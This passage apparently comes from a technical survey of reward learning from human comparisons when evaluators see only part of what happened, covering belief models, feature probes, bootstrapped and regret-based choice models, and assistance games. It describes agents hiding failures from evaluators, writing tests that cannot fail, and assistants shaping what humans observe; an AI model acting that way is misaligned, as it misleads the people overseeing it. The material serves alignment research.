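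The first term is the sampling error, the only one that shrinks as N grows. The second comes from errors in the model of the world. The third comes from *regularisation*, in which the proof adds a small number ζ to the measured variation of each feature. Without ζ, the proof would fail if the compared episodes hardly differed in some feature. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly in proportion to ε, so for small ε the last two terms together grow like √ε. Halving this part of the bound requires reducing the belief error to a quarter. Once the number of comparisons exceeds roughly 1/ε times a factor that depends on the task, more feedback hardly improves the bound.

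The result is more useful for these rates than for its actual values. The number k is 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ), where x is the largest difference in return that the model allows. If x is 16, the gap between the best and worst logs in the CUDA task, 1/k is about 9 million. An evaluator who rarely errs reveals little about the size of a difference in return, as is also true with full observation. In the researchers' own synthetic tests, the errors followed the pattern that the theorem predicts.

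The condition on α also excludes tasks like the CUDA installation. Installed drivers stay installed, so states with and without them can lead to entirely different next states. This makes κ_P 0, so α cannot fall below 1, however vague the observations are. Zolnouri and Cayci note that their condition is sufficient but not necessary and can be too strict when the world is nearly deterministic.

Unlike Theorem 5.4, Theorem 6.9 applies even when the choices don't determine the returns, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Its error measure counts errors in the weights more in directions where the compared episodes vary more. Suppose the observer always gives two events equal probability, like the two kinds of success in the CUDA task. No comparison then separates their values, so shifting value from one to the other adds almost nothing to the measured error. The bound can therefore be small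 even when the learner has the two values badly wrong.

### Whose belief is wrong

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the evaluator chooses according to the correct Bayesian belief, calculated from the true model of the world, and that only the learner's estimate of this belief is wrong. In the theory of Lang and colleagues, the evaluator's own belief may be false, and the learner has to know this belief at least approximately.

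If the evaluator's beliefs are wrong, giving the learner a more accurate model of the world doesn't help it infer what the evaluator values. Suppose that a working program is worth 1 per step, and that the evaluator thinks the status light is never wrong. They then see a difference in value of 1 between a single step that ends with a green light and one that ends with a red light. A learner with the true model calculates an 85% chance of a working program after green and 38% after red, a difference in value of only 0.47. To explain the evaluator's choices, it infers that a working program is worth about 2.1. An agent trained on this value might make repairs that the evaluator doesn't think are worthwhile.

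The evaluators also differ in what they see and when they judge. In Zolnouri and Cayci's model, the actions are part of the record, so an evaluator would notice an agent adding `2>/dev/null` to a command. The evaluator also values each step by what they believe at that step, so if they learn from the last line of a log that the program was broken all along, the value of the earlier steps stays the same. In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator forms a belief about the whole episode after seeing all of it, and would give those steps a lower value.

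The last part of Zolnouri and Cayci's argument doesn't seem to require the evaluator's beliefs to be correct. They point out that the learner can get its estimate of those beliefs from any source, as long as it is close to the beliefs behind the choices. If the evaluator chose based on a false belief and the learner's estimate were close to it, the same calculation should limit the error in the weights. But the learner would then need data about what the evaluator believes, which recordings of the world don't contain.

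## Theory: beliefs about features instead of whole histories

Someone reading a log probably asks whether the program works and whether it is safe, and doesn't assign probabilities to 10²⁰ possible histories. Lang and Forré build their model on judgements about features like these, so describing an evaluator's beliefs takes far fewer numbers. The theory also covers learners whose features differ from the evaluator's, which matters because a developer can't look up which features the evaluator uses.

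### Two returns from one set of values

A *feature* is any property that an episode can have to some degree. The *ontology* λ gives the true strength of each feature in each state sequence, and the *feature belief function* ε gives the strengths that the evaluator believes in after seeing an observation sequence. The evaluator's values are a reward Rᵢ for each feature i. Together these produce a true return and a believed return:

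G(s) = Σᵢ λᵢ(s) Rᵢ

G_O(o) = Σᵢ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ

The believed return G_O takes the place of B·G in the logistic formula.

Suppose a coding agent writes a program, and the evaluator cares about whether it works and whether it leaks users' data. Working has a reward of 10 and leaking has a reward of −8. Only a working program can leak. A program that works and leaks has feature strengths (1, 1) and a return of 2. After seeing a smooth demonstration, the evaluator believes there is a 90% chance that the program works and a 30% chance that it leaks. The believed strengths are therefore (0.9, 0.3), and the believed return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 6.6.

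Strengths don't have to be probabilities. If a feature is the number of bugs, the evaluator's belief is the number they expect. The evaluator can also hold beliefs that no possible history satisfies. For example, they might think that a proof has no gaps and that its theorem is false. No row of a belief matrix can represent this, because each row is a probability distribution over possible histories.

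### The belief matrix as a special case

The belief-matrix model is the case where the features are the states of the world and the strength of each feature is the discounted number of visits to that state. In the robot example, only holding the ball has a reward, which is 1. The strength of that feature is therefore the return of the episode, and the strength the evaluator expects is the believed return.

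Modeling beliefs about features instead of whole histories takes much less work, because the evaluator's beliefs affect their choices only through the expected number of visits to each state. Two people who believe events happened in very different orders will make the same choices if they expect the same visit counts and have the same values.

### What the feedback leaves open

Let Λ be the table of true strengths, with one row per state sequence and one column per feature, and let E be the corresponding table of believed strengths, with one row per observation sequence. Then G = ΛR and G_O = ER. Let V be the set of rewards the learner considers possible, which might be all rewards or only those that meet some restriction. The theory requires V to be a vector space, so sums and multiples of rewards in V are also in V.

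Suppose the learner knows the believed returns and finds some R̃ in V that reproduces them. Then E(R̃ − R) = 0, so the difference R̃ − R lies in the kernel of E as well as in V. The inferred returns differ from the true ones by Λ(R̃ − R). The set of all such errors is the ambiguity:

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

If the features are states, Λ is the matrix Γ and E is BΓ. The expression then becomes ker B ∩ im Γ, which is the ambiguity from the original theorem. As before, choices also leave a constant undetermined, and an appendix by Lang and Forré adapts the theory to this case.

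Theorem 2.11 shows that a model is *complete*, meaning that its ambiguity contains only zero, if the believed strengths across all the observations shown *span* the true strengths that can occur. Spanning means that each row of Λ is a weighted sum of rows of E. An episode's return is then the same weighted sum of believed returns, whatever the rewards are, so the evaluator doesn't have to see the episode or understand what happened in it.

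### A complete case and an incomplete one

In the coding example, suppose the learner knows ε but not the two rewards. The evaluator compares three observations. In the first, the agent obviously did nothing, so both strengths and the return are 0. The second is a smooth demonstration, with strengths (0.9, 0.3). The third is a smooth demonstration with a clean security scan, with strengths (0.9, 0.1).

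With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the scanned program to the unscanned one 83% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in value of 1.6. The two observations differ only in the evaluator's belief about leaks, which is 0.2 lower for the scanned program, so a leak must be worth −1.6/0.2 = −8. The evaluator also values the unscanned program at 6.6 more than doing nothing. Without the suspected leak, this value would be 6.6 + 0.3 × 8 = 9. The evaluator's belief that the program works is 0.9, so a working program is worth 9/0.9 = 10.

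The learner can now value a program that certainly works and certainly leaks, although no observation ever led the evaluator to believe in one. Its strengths are

(1, 1) = (40/9) × (0.9, 0.3) − (30/9) × (0.9, 0.1)

and the same weights applied to the believed returns of 6.6 and 8.2 give 2. The weights are large because the evaluator's suspicion varies so little, and they would enlarge any sampling error as well.

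Without the security scan, the evaluator sees demonstrations of varying quality and always thinks that a third of working programs leak, so their beliefs are (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2) or (0.3, 0.1). These are all multiples of (3, 1), so any number of comparisons determines only that three times the reward for working plus the reward for leaking is 22. The table compares three of the solutions.

| | Works 10, leaks −8 (true) | Works 7.33, leaks 0 | Works 5, leaks 7 |
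|---|---|---|---|
| Believed return, smooth demonstration | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Believed return, poor demonstration | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Return, works without a leak | 10 | 7.33 | 5 |
| Return, works and leaks | 2 | 7.33 | 12 |

An agent trained on the last column would add leaks on purpose. More demonstrations wouldn't help, but the security scan would, because it changes one belief without changing the other in proportion. A restriction on V would help too. If the learner knew in advance that a leak is 0.8 times as bad as a working program is good, only the true rewards would fit.

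Features also solve part of the problem in the CUDA task. If the evaluator's features are installed drivers, working CUDA, a visible failure and a hidden failure, the evaluator treats the two kinds of success as the same, so the learner can no longer raise the reward for one while lowering it for the other. In the version with r = 1 and equal suspicions of 0.5, the rewards for these features are 1, 10, −5 and −6, but rewards of 1, 13, −2 and 0 lead to the same choices, so the learner still can't tell how bad a hidden failure is.

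One more kind of log would settle the value of a hidden failure. If some agents stop after installing the drivers and leave a note saying so, and the evaluator believes it, this log has a believed return of 1, against −2 for the silent log. At β = 1, the evaluator then prefers the log with the note 95% of the time. The difference of 3 comes entirely from the evaluator's 50% suspicion that the silent log hides a failure, so a hidden failure must be worth −6.

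### Covering: when the learner's features differ

All this assumes that the learner knows which features the evaluator uses. Lang and Forré relax the assumption with the notion of *covering*. Write the learner's own model with hats: Λ̂, Ê and V̂. It covers the evaluator's model if, for every reward R in V, some R̂ in V̂ produces both the same returns and the same believed returns:

Λ̂R̂ = ΛR and ÊR̂ = ER

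According to Theorem 3.2, a learner with a complete, covering model can find the true returns. It picks any R̂ that reproduces the believed returns and calculates Λ̂R̂. Covering guarantees that at least one such R̂ gives the true returns, and completeness guarantees that they all give the same returns.

For example, the learner might divide programs into those that work safely and those that work but leak. The evaluator's belief of (0.9, 0.3) then becomes (0.6, 0.3), because subtracting the 30% chance that the program works but leaks from the 90% chance that it works leaves a 60% chance that it works safely. With the security scan available, the learner infers rewards of 10 and 2. Neither number is the evaluator's reward for a leak, but every return they give is correct.

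A learner whose only feature is whether the program works does not cover the evaluator's model. If the evaluator sees security scans, the feedback reveals the mistake, because the learner predicts a 50% preference for the scanned program and the evaluator prefers it 83% of the time. Without scans, the learner fits every choice perfectly with a reward of 7.33 for a working program, and its model is complete, but it values a leaking program at 7.33 instead of 2. So a good fit to the feedback doesn't establish covering, which also concerns returns that nobody has observed. This is the theory's weakest point as a practical guide, because a developer cannot directly check covering, the condition that matters most.

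The naive learner fails for the same reason. In its model, an episode's actual return always equals the return the evaluator believes it has. This leaves no ambiguity, but the model cannot represent an evaluator who mistakes an episode they would value at −5 for one worth −2.

Adding features makes covering more likely and completeness less likely. With demonstrations alone, a learner that adds leaks as a second feature goes from a single wrong answer to a line of answers that contains the right one. A covering model is at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. If a change of R alters some returns but no believed return, the covering model must contain a change that does the same. A richer description of events therefore cannot make up for feedback that was already uninformative.

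### Translating between feature sets

Theorem 3.5 connects covering to a linear translation between the two sets of features. Suppose there is a fixed matrix Ψ that turns the learner's strengths into the evaluator's, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believes:

λ(s) = Ψ λ̂(s) and ε(o) = Ψ ε̂(o)

If the learner allows every reward on its own features, its model then covers the evaluator's. The matching R̂ assigns each of the learner's features the total reward of what that feature translates into. In the coding example, "works but leaks" translates into one unit of working and one unit of leaking, so its reward is 10 − 8 = 2.

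The converse holds when every reward on the evaluator's features is possible. If an evaluator assigns a reward of 1 to one feature and 0 to all others, the evaluator's returns equal the strengths of that feature. Covering guarantees an R̂ that reproduces these returns, so the numbers in R̂ are the weights that translate the learner's features into that feature. These weights form one row of Ψ, and repeating the process for each of the evaluator's other features gives the remaining rows.

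Ψ has to exist, but the learner doesn't have to know it. The same Ψ must also work for both events and beliefs. If one matrix translated perfectly between the two descriptions of what happened, but the evaluator's beliefs needed a different matrix, the rewards the learner inferred from those beliefs would be wrong when applied to events.

### Beliefs that the learner can get wrong

Lang and Forré's extended example, symmetry, shows that a covering model can even contain false claims about the evaluator. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a table. The cup can end up on the left, on the right or broken on the floor. The evaluator values a cup on either side at 4 and a broken cup at −6. Something blocks the evaluator's view, and they give the three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for a believed return of 2.

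Suppose the learner wrongly thinks the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Its errors about the left and right sides cancel if it considers only rewards that are equal for both. The evaluator compares this view with a clear view of a broken cup and reveals a difference of 8. The learner reasons that an 80% chance of an intact cup adds 8, so it correctly concludes that an intact cup is worth 10 more than a broken one.

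The restriction also removes ambiguity. If the evaluator always considered the left three times as likely as the right, an unrestricted learner could not separate the rewards for the two sides. A learner restricted to treating mirror images alike needs only one reward value for both sides, and could replace the two features with "the cup is on the table".

The errors stop cancelling if the evaluator slightly prefers one side. With rewards of 5 for the left and 3 for the right, the believed return rises to 2.4, and no reward that treats the sides alike can give the correct returns for both. The learner needs a good reason, beyond the mirror symmetry of the room, to think that the evaluator's values are symmetric.

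### Borrowing the features of a foundation model

Few tasks come with a short list of features or an obvious symmetry. Lang and Forré therefore propose taking the learner's features from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model. The network converts any input text into a long list of internal numbers, called activations. If the activations capture enough of the distinctions people make, a linear translation from them to the evaluator's features may exist, and the learner does not need to find it.

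The developer would run the foundation model twice on each episode. The first run uses the full record, and the model's activations give λ̂(s). The second uses what the evaluator saw, with a prompt about what the evaluator would believe, and the activations give ε̂(o). The developer then fits a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations, so that its values on ε̂(o) explain the evaluator's choices. The probe's weights are R̂. Applying them to λ̂(s) gives a return for each full record, which can serve as the reward for training an agent.

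Most of this machinery already exists in ordinary reward models, which *reward-lens* (2026) describes as ending in a single weight vector that turns internal features into a score. The new part is that the proposed model learns from the evaluator's view but scores the events behind it, whereas an ordinary reward model uses responses for both steps.

The proposal assumes that the activations represent the evaluator's features linearly, that they include all the features that matter, and that the second reading captures what the evaluator believes. The comparisons must also be varied enough for completeness, which is hard to achieve with thousands of activations. No one appears to have published a test of the whole procedure, but research from 2025 and 2026 bears on the separate assumptions.

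### Evidence for the separate steps

Language models represent what other people believe. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, stories about characters with false beliefs. Linear probes on the models' activations could recover both the character's belief and the true state of affairs. When the researchers pushed the activations along the directions the probes had found, the models performed differently on questions about beliefs, including types of question the probes had not been trained on. The models therefore seem to use this information. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as input. The four combinations of true and false beliefs in the paper's data formed separate clusters in the model's activations.

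This is encouraging for access to beliefs, but covering also needs the evaluator's belief in the same coordinates as the facts. If a model stores "the character thinks the box is full" along one direction and "the box is full" along another, a probe fitted to the first direction has no weight on the second. A prompt might put the belief in the same coordinates as the facts if it got the model to process the observations as the evaluator would, instead of describing the evaluator from outside.

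Some evidence suggests that context can shift a model's representations in this way. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The researchers consider this consistent with the model playing a role that the conversation suggests. If so, the right prompt might make the model represent the evaluator's beliefs along its own direction for facts. But in the same experiments, pushing along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A probe fitted on short observations, as the proposal requires, may therefore measure something else when applied to full records.

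The representations of other people's beliefs are also less dependable than those of the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that they improve with model size and with training to follow instructions, but change with the wording of the prompt even when it shouldn't matter. A developer who tried several wordings would get several versions of ε̂ and might have no way to tell which matched the evaluator.

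*Features as Rewards* (2026) closely parallels the last step, training on a probe. It uses simple probes on a model's activations as the reward for teaching another model to make factually correct claims. The researchers argue that these probes need relatively few labels because the probed model has already learned the relevant features. But the labels are about the claims themselves, and the method doesn't separately model what an evaluator believes. It therefore tests whether a probe can act as a reward, but doesn't test whether rewards fitted to beliefs carry over to facts.

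That transfer is hard for a reason related to a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that if feedback depends only on an AI system's behaviour, no training strategy is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. The system may learn to simulate the evaluator instead. The theorem doesn't rule out Lang and Forré's proposal, which uses activations as well as behaviour, but a similar problem can arise inside the probe.

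Suppose the activations contain one feature for whether a program works and another for whether it would look to the evaluator as if it works. An evaluator who trusts demonstrations assigns both features a strength of 0.9 after a good demonstration and 0.3 after a poor one. A probe that puts a reward of 10 on the first feature then fits the evaluator's choices as well as a probe that puts 10 on the second. On the full record of a broken program with a convincing demonstration, the true strengths are 0 and 1, so the first probe gives a return of 0 and the second gives 10.

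In the terms of Theorem 2.11, (0, 1) is not in the span of the believed strengths. The developer could supply this missing direction by sometimes showing the evaluator an audit of a program that looked fine in its demonstration but turned out to be broken. The evaluator would then believe that the program both looked fine and was broken, and their choices would separate the two probes. The audits needn't cover every program, but people must be able to audit at least some programs of this kind.

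## Theory: other accounts of what the evaluator cannot see

In the models so far, the evaluator doesn't see part of what happened during the episode. An evaluator who watches a two-second clip of a robot also doesn't know what the robot will do next. Choices can also depend on things the learner doesn't know, such as the evaluator's mood or income. Researchers have written choice models for both situations, and these models differ in how much a learner can infer.

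### The future after the clip

Suppose someone who cares only about winning compares two clips from the middle of a chess game. All rewards within the clips are 0, so the standard model predicts a coin toss, but most people would pick the clip that ends in the stronger position. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore score a clip h by its *bootstrapped return*, R(h) + V(s_T). R(h) is the sum of the rewards within the clip, and V(s_T) is the further reward that the evaluator expects after its last state. The choice formula is

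P(h ≻ h′) = σ([R(h) + V(s_T)] − [R(h′) + V(s′_T′)])

The evaluator sees everything in the clip but not what follows it. V contains all their beliefs about the future. These beliefs may be wrong, and the learner doesn't know them.

The learner can still recover the rewards, because V depends only on the last state and so cancels out when two clips end in the same state. Suppose a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and each step has a reward of −1. The evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. They set V at 8 for the left edge and 5 for a square that is really closer to the treasure. One step to the left edge scores −1 + 8 = 7, and two steps to the closer square score −2 + 5 = 3, so the evaluator prefers the wrong direction 98% of the time. But they prefer reaching the left edge in one step to reaching it in two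 73% of the time, and from this the learner can correctly infer the reward of −1 per step. The learner can then attribute the rest of the first preference to V.

Marklund and Van Roy prove a more general version, in which the evaluator only has to pick the clip they prefer more than half the time. Comparisons of long clips then reveal the sizes of the rewards. Suppose the best action is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. If the evaluator is indifferent between 100 repetitions of a third action and a clip with 30 best and 70 worst actions, and both clips end in the same state, the third action must be worth 0.3. Even the choices of an evaluator who never errs can therefore reveal more than the order of the rewards. However, the proof allows any sequence of states and actions as a clip, including ones that could never happen.

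The theorem also requires that the evaluator's preferences between endless futures come from some reward function, and that their preferences between clips match their preferences between the futures they imagine. In those imagined futures, the long-run average reward must not depend on how the clip ended. This last condition excludes an evaluator who thinks that the robot may end up either permanently at its goal or permanently broken.

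In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, the method recovered the same rewards from two artificial evaluators with different beliefs. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Comparing clips that ended in the same state made learning faster.

### Mistaking means for ends

Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may only want to stay healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can go wrong if a learner confuses the two. If two one-step clips start in the same state, the reward of that state cancels, and the evaluator's choice depends only on the value V of the two end states. A learner that uses the standard model explains the choice by the rewards of those end states, so it learns V, up to a constant, as if it were the reward. From longer clips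 it learns a mixture of reward and value.

This can lead to the worst possible behaviour. In the paper's example, an agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1/15. It then reaches a preparatory state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can move on to the goal, where the reward is 20, and then it returns to the waiting state. An agent that always moves on needs 17 steps per round on average, so its average reward is (20 − 1)/17 ≈ 1.12 per step.

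Relative to the waiting state, V is about 16.8 for the preparatory state and 18.9 for the goal. If the learner treats these values as rewards, staying in the preparatory state earns 16.8 per step, while moving on earns only (16.8 + 18.9)/17 ≈ 2.1. The trained agent therefore stays there forever and loses 1 in true reward at every step. With these numbers, a mixture of 87% true reward and 13% value has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value is enough to cause this if the goal is sufficiently valuable and hard to reach.

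They chose this environment to make the problem severe. The problem requires a rewarding state that the agent can rarely visit and a low-reward preparatory state where it can stay. They expect the same problem in more complex environments with these features, but their theorem covers only the example.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V\*(s) be the highest average return an agent can get from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be its average return if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The *regret* of a clip is the total shortfall of its actions:

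regret(h) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(h ≻ h′) = σ(regret(h′) − regret(h))

For example, suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with probability 1/1000. Buying it has an average return of −0.9, so its regret is 0.9 whether or not it wins. Now suppose an evaluator compares a clip of someone buying a winning ticket with a clip of someone not buying one. An evaluator who judges by regret prefers the first clip only 29% of the time. Under the standard model, they would almost always prefer it.

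The evaluator in this model has complete knowledge of how the world works and which action is best. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. A later section describes their tests of the model on people. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip equals V\*(s₀) − [R(h) + V\*(s_T)]. Regret and bootstrapped return therefore predict the same choices between clips with the same starting state if the evaluator's V is V\*.

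The models differ when the evaluator's beliefs are false. An evaluator who thinks the grid wraps around may think the best move is a step to the left. A learner that uses the real grid and models the evaluator as knowing it can explain this choice only by inferring a nonexistent reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's model avoids this error if people choose by bootstrapped return. If people choose by regret under false beliefs, none of the learners Marklund and Van Roy compare is guaranteed to find the right rewards.

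A learner can also misread regret-based choices as standard ones and so take each action's negative regret, Q\* − V\*, as its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this case. Marklund and Van Roy show that the mistake doesn't change which policy is best if the evaluator understands the environment. An action's negative regret is its reward plus the expected change in V\*, so the mistake amounts to potential shaping. Misreading bootstrapped returns is more dangerous because they include the value of the last state without subtracting the value of the first.

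Even an evaluator who knows the best action may not know how well the agent will perform it. Suppose a road along a cliff is worth 10 if a self-driving car stays on it and −100 if the car falls off, and a longer, safe road is worth 6. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but for a car with a 10% chance of falling off, it is worth −1 on average. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate the shortfall relative to the policy that the evaluator expects the agent to follow, instead of the optimal one. They argue that evaluators should ideally judge by what the agent can achieve after training on the evaluators' choices, but they don't propose calculating this theoretical standard in practice.

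### Hidden events or an unseen future

The bootstrapped return and the belief matrix can lead to different rewards from the same choices. Suppose a coding agent repairs a program, and a working program is worth 5 to the evaluator. Some logs contain a report that all tests passed. The evaluator thinks the program works with probability 0.9 if there is a report and 0.5 if there isn't. The believed returns are 4.5 and 2.5, so the evaluator prefers a log with a report to one without 88% of the time. The evaluator also compares some audited programs, and those choices show that a working program is worth 5.

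A belief-aware learner, given these beliefs, predicts a difference of 0.4 × 5 = 2 between the logs. The difference it finds is exactly 2, so it assigns the report itself a reward of 0. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return treats the log as a full account of events. If both logs end with the same closing message, V cancels, and this learner assigns the report a reward of 2. Training an agent on that reward encourages it to write tests that can't fail.

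Now suppose the evaluator cares only whether the program works next month. The short clips stop just after the report would appear, and nothing in them is hidden. The evaluator again prefers the clip with the report 88% of the time. In longer clips, which show both programs working until someone retires them, the evaluator has no preference. The bootstrapped learner therefore assigns the report a reward of 0 and attributes the difference of 2 to V. But for a belief-aware learner that considers only events within the short clips, B is the identity matrix, so it assigns the report a reward of 2.

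| Where the evaluator expects the benefit | Reward for the report, bootstrapped return | Reward for the report, belief matrix |
|---|---|---|
| In hidden events during the clip | 2 | 0 |
| After the clip ends | 0 | 2 |

Extending the state sequences in the belief matrix past the end of the clip would make the bootstrapped return a special case of the believed return, in which the evaluator knows the past and guesses the future. The belief-aware learner would have to be given these guesses in advance, whereas Marklund and Van Roy's learner estimates V from the choices. But their method depends on the evaluator knowing the last state. If two clips end with the same image but leave the evaluator with different beliefs about the underlying state, V no longer cancels. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining their model with that of Lang and colleagues in future work.

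### An evaluator whose mood changes

In Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, the evaluator sees the whole episode, and the learner lacks the evaluator's *internal state* u, such as amusement, frustration or confidence in a text. This state can change at every step and affects the reward. With logistic noise, the probability that the evaluator prefers the first of two episodes at a given step is

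P(first preferred) = σ(r(s, u, a) − r(s′, u′, a′))

where the unprimed symbols describe the first episode and the primed ones the second.

Suppose a joke in a chatbot's answer is worth 2 to a relaxed reader and −1 to an impatient one, and a long introduction makes the reader impatient. The reader then prefers the joke to a neutral sentence worth 0 88% of the time after a short introduction and 27% of the time after a long one. A learner that scores each sentence separately can't represent this difference. A learner that scores the joke together with the preceding text can recover both values, even without information about impatience.

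Kausik and colleagues prove that the average reward for each visible history is enough to rank policies, so the learner does not need to identify the internal state. For their learning algorithms, they assume that the visible history determines this state, which avoids the averaging over choice probabilities that makes random observations difficult.

Feedback during the episode can make learning much faster. One example is a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit. With four digits and ten options for each, a person who hears the clicks needs at most 40 tries, while one who learns only whether the lock opened may need 10,000.

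The objective here is the evaluator's satisfaction, including the effect of their mood. If flattery at the start makes a reader enjoy the rest of a mediocre answer more, this counts as a real improvement. Lang and colleagues' model instead separates what looks good to the evaluator from what is good by the evaluator's own values.

### Context that the learner cannot see

Choices from many people raise a related problem if the learner doesn't know who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such missing information *hidden context*, written z. It can also be the day of the week or the instructions the evaluator received. If u(a, z) is the value of option a in context z, then

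P(a ≻ b) = the probability that u(a, z) > u(b, z)

with ties counting as half. There is no separate noise term, because the random errors of a single evaluator can be part of z.

In their example, a chatbot advises students about college, and its customers choose whether to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of the customers have low incomes and value the information at 10, while the others value it at −1 because it wastes their time. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of customers choose not to see it, so the trained chatbot leaves it out. If the low-income students valued the information at only 2, the average would be −0.4, but everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover even the ranking of options by average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

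The standard method instead ranks each option by its average probability of winning against the others, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context causes the same kind of random variation for every option. The two rankings differ in the grant example because a minority cares much more than the majority. People can also benefit from misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count.

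Differences in evaluators' beliefs can also be hidden context. If half the evaluators in the CUDA task are sure that a silent log means the agent stopped, and the other half are sure that it hides a failure, the group prefers the silent log to a visible failure less often than a single evaluator with a suspicion of 0.5 would. A learner that models the group as that single evaluator will infer the wrong values, even though it has the average suspicion right.

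Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each option, so that a wide spread suggests hidden context. They tested this on human comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the learner which criterion applied. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The rate was 13% for a model that learned distributions and ranked answers by a pessimistic score. That model judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, against 68% for the standard model. The method reduces the harm from hidden context but doesn't recover the average values, which the theorem shows is impossible in general.

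### When the assistant controls the view

In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI assistant act in the same world and share one reward function, which only the human knows at first. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the case where each may see only part of the world and the assistant can change what the human sees. A Boltzmann-rational human who has seen the history h chooses an action a with probability proportional to

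exp(β · expected return of a given h)

The assistant *interferes* with observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and given the human strictly more information. Hiding an error message is one example. Naive training can reward interference, but in this setting the human also acts on what they see. Suppose an experiment is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, and the installation succeeds half the time. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so a rational human skips it and gets 0. With a log, they run it only after a success and get 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on.

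But even an assistant that fully shares the human's goals can have reasons to interfere. If it knows which versions of CUDA are compatible with the human's other software but can't send a message, it can remove the incompatible ones from the list. If the human knows that the assistant does this, they learn more from the shorter list than from the full one. The assistant can also interfere to learn what the human wants. In one example, it makes two similar computers look like different types to find out which type the human prefers.

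A human who makes mistakes gives the assistant another reason. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show them the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. After reading the summary, they value the better setting at 4. With β = 1, the results are:

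| What the human reads | Perceived difference | Chance of error | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Manual, better setting worth 7 | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, better setting worth 1 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |

The human averages 3.86 with the manual, less than with the summary. The manual leads them to make many more mistakes when little is at stake and hardly any fewer when much is at stake, so a helpful assistant shows the summary if β is above about 0.77. Below that, the human errs so often that a difference of 7 between the options makes them noticeably more accurate than a difference of 4. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that a sufficiently reliable human does better without extra information if that information never changes which option is best.

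Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but length plays no part in the calculation. The result comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when options are closer in value. The benefit is small, less than 2% of the average value. The summary also makes the human's choices less informative, because a learner can infer from them only the average difference of 4, not whether the better setting is worth 1 or 7.

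Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game to see how much an assistant should hide. Each of five products is worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, choosing those with the lowest expected second number, and the human makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among the rest. The researchers simulated 30,000 rounds per setting.

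When the assistant knew two of the second numbers and the human chose almost at random (β = 0.01), hiding four products worked best, since it in effect made the choice for the human. As the human became more reliable, hiding products did more harm because it wasted what the human knew. For a human who always picks the highest number they see, the average payoff works out at 1.33 with nothing hidden, 1.35 with one product hidden and 1.21 with four hidden. When the assistant had no private information, every additional hidden product lowered the payoff. Hiding products helped more as the assistant's private information increased. The simulated human didn't try to infer anything from which products were missing, although a person who knew the assistant's policy could do so.

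## Simulations with artificial evaluators

When a program plays the evaluator, researchers know the true rewards and the evaluator's beliefs exactly, so they can check whether a learner behaves as the theory predicts. They can't learn from such a simulation whether people hold beliefs like the program's, or whether a developer could find out what people believe.

### Two learners in the software tasks

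Lang and colleagues ran the CUDA and NumPy tasks with an artificial evaluator that follows their formula. They trained each learner on 28 pairs of episodes, using the evaluator's exact choice probabilities, so there was no sampling error. Each learner fitted a reward for each state by logistic regression. They then calculated the agent's policy with value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy when the rewards and the environment are known. The naive and belief-aware learners differed only in their choice model.

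The table shows what the agent does after installing the drivers or Python, with the policy's true value in brackets. The penalty r is 1 throughout.

| Setting | Naive learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
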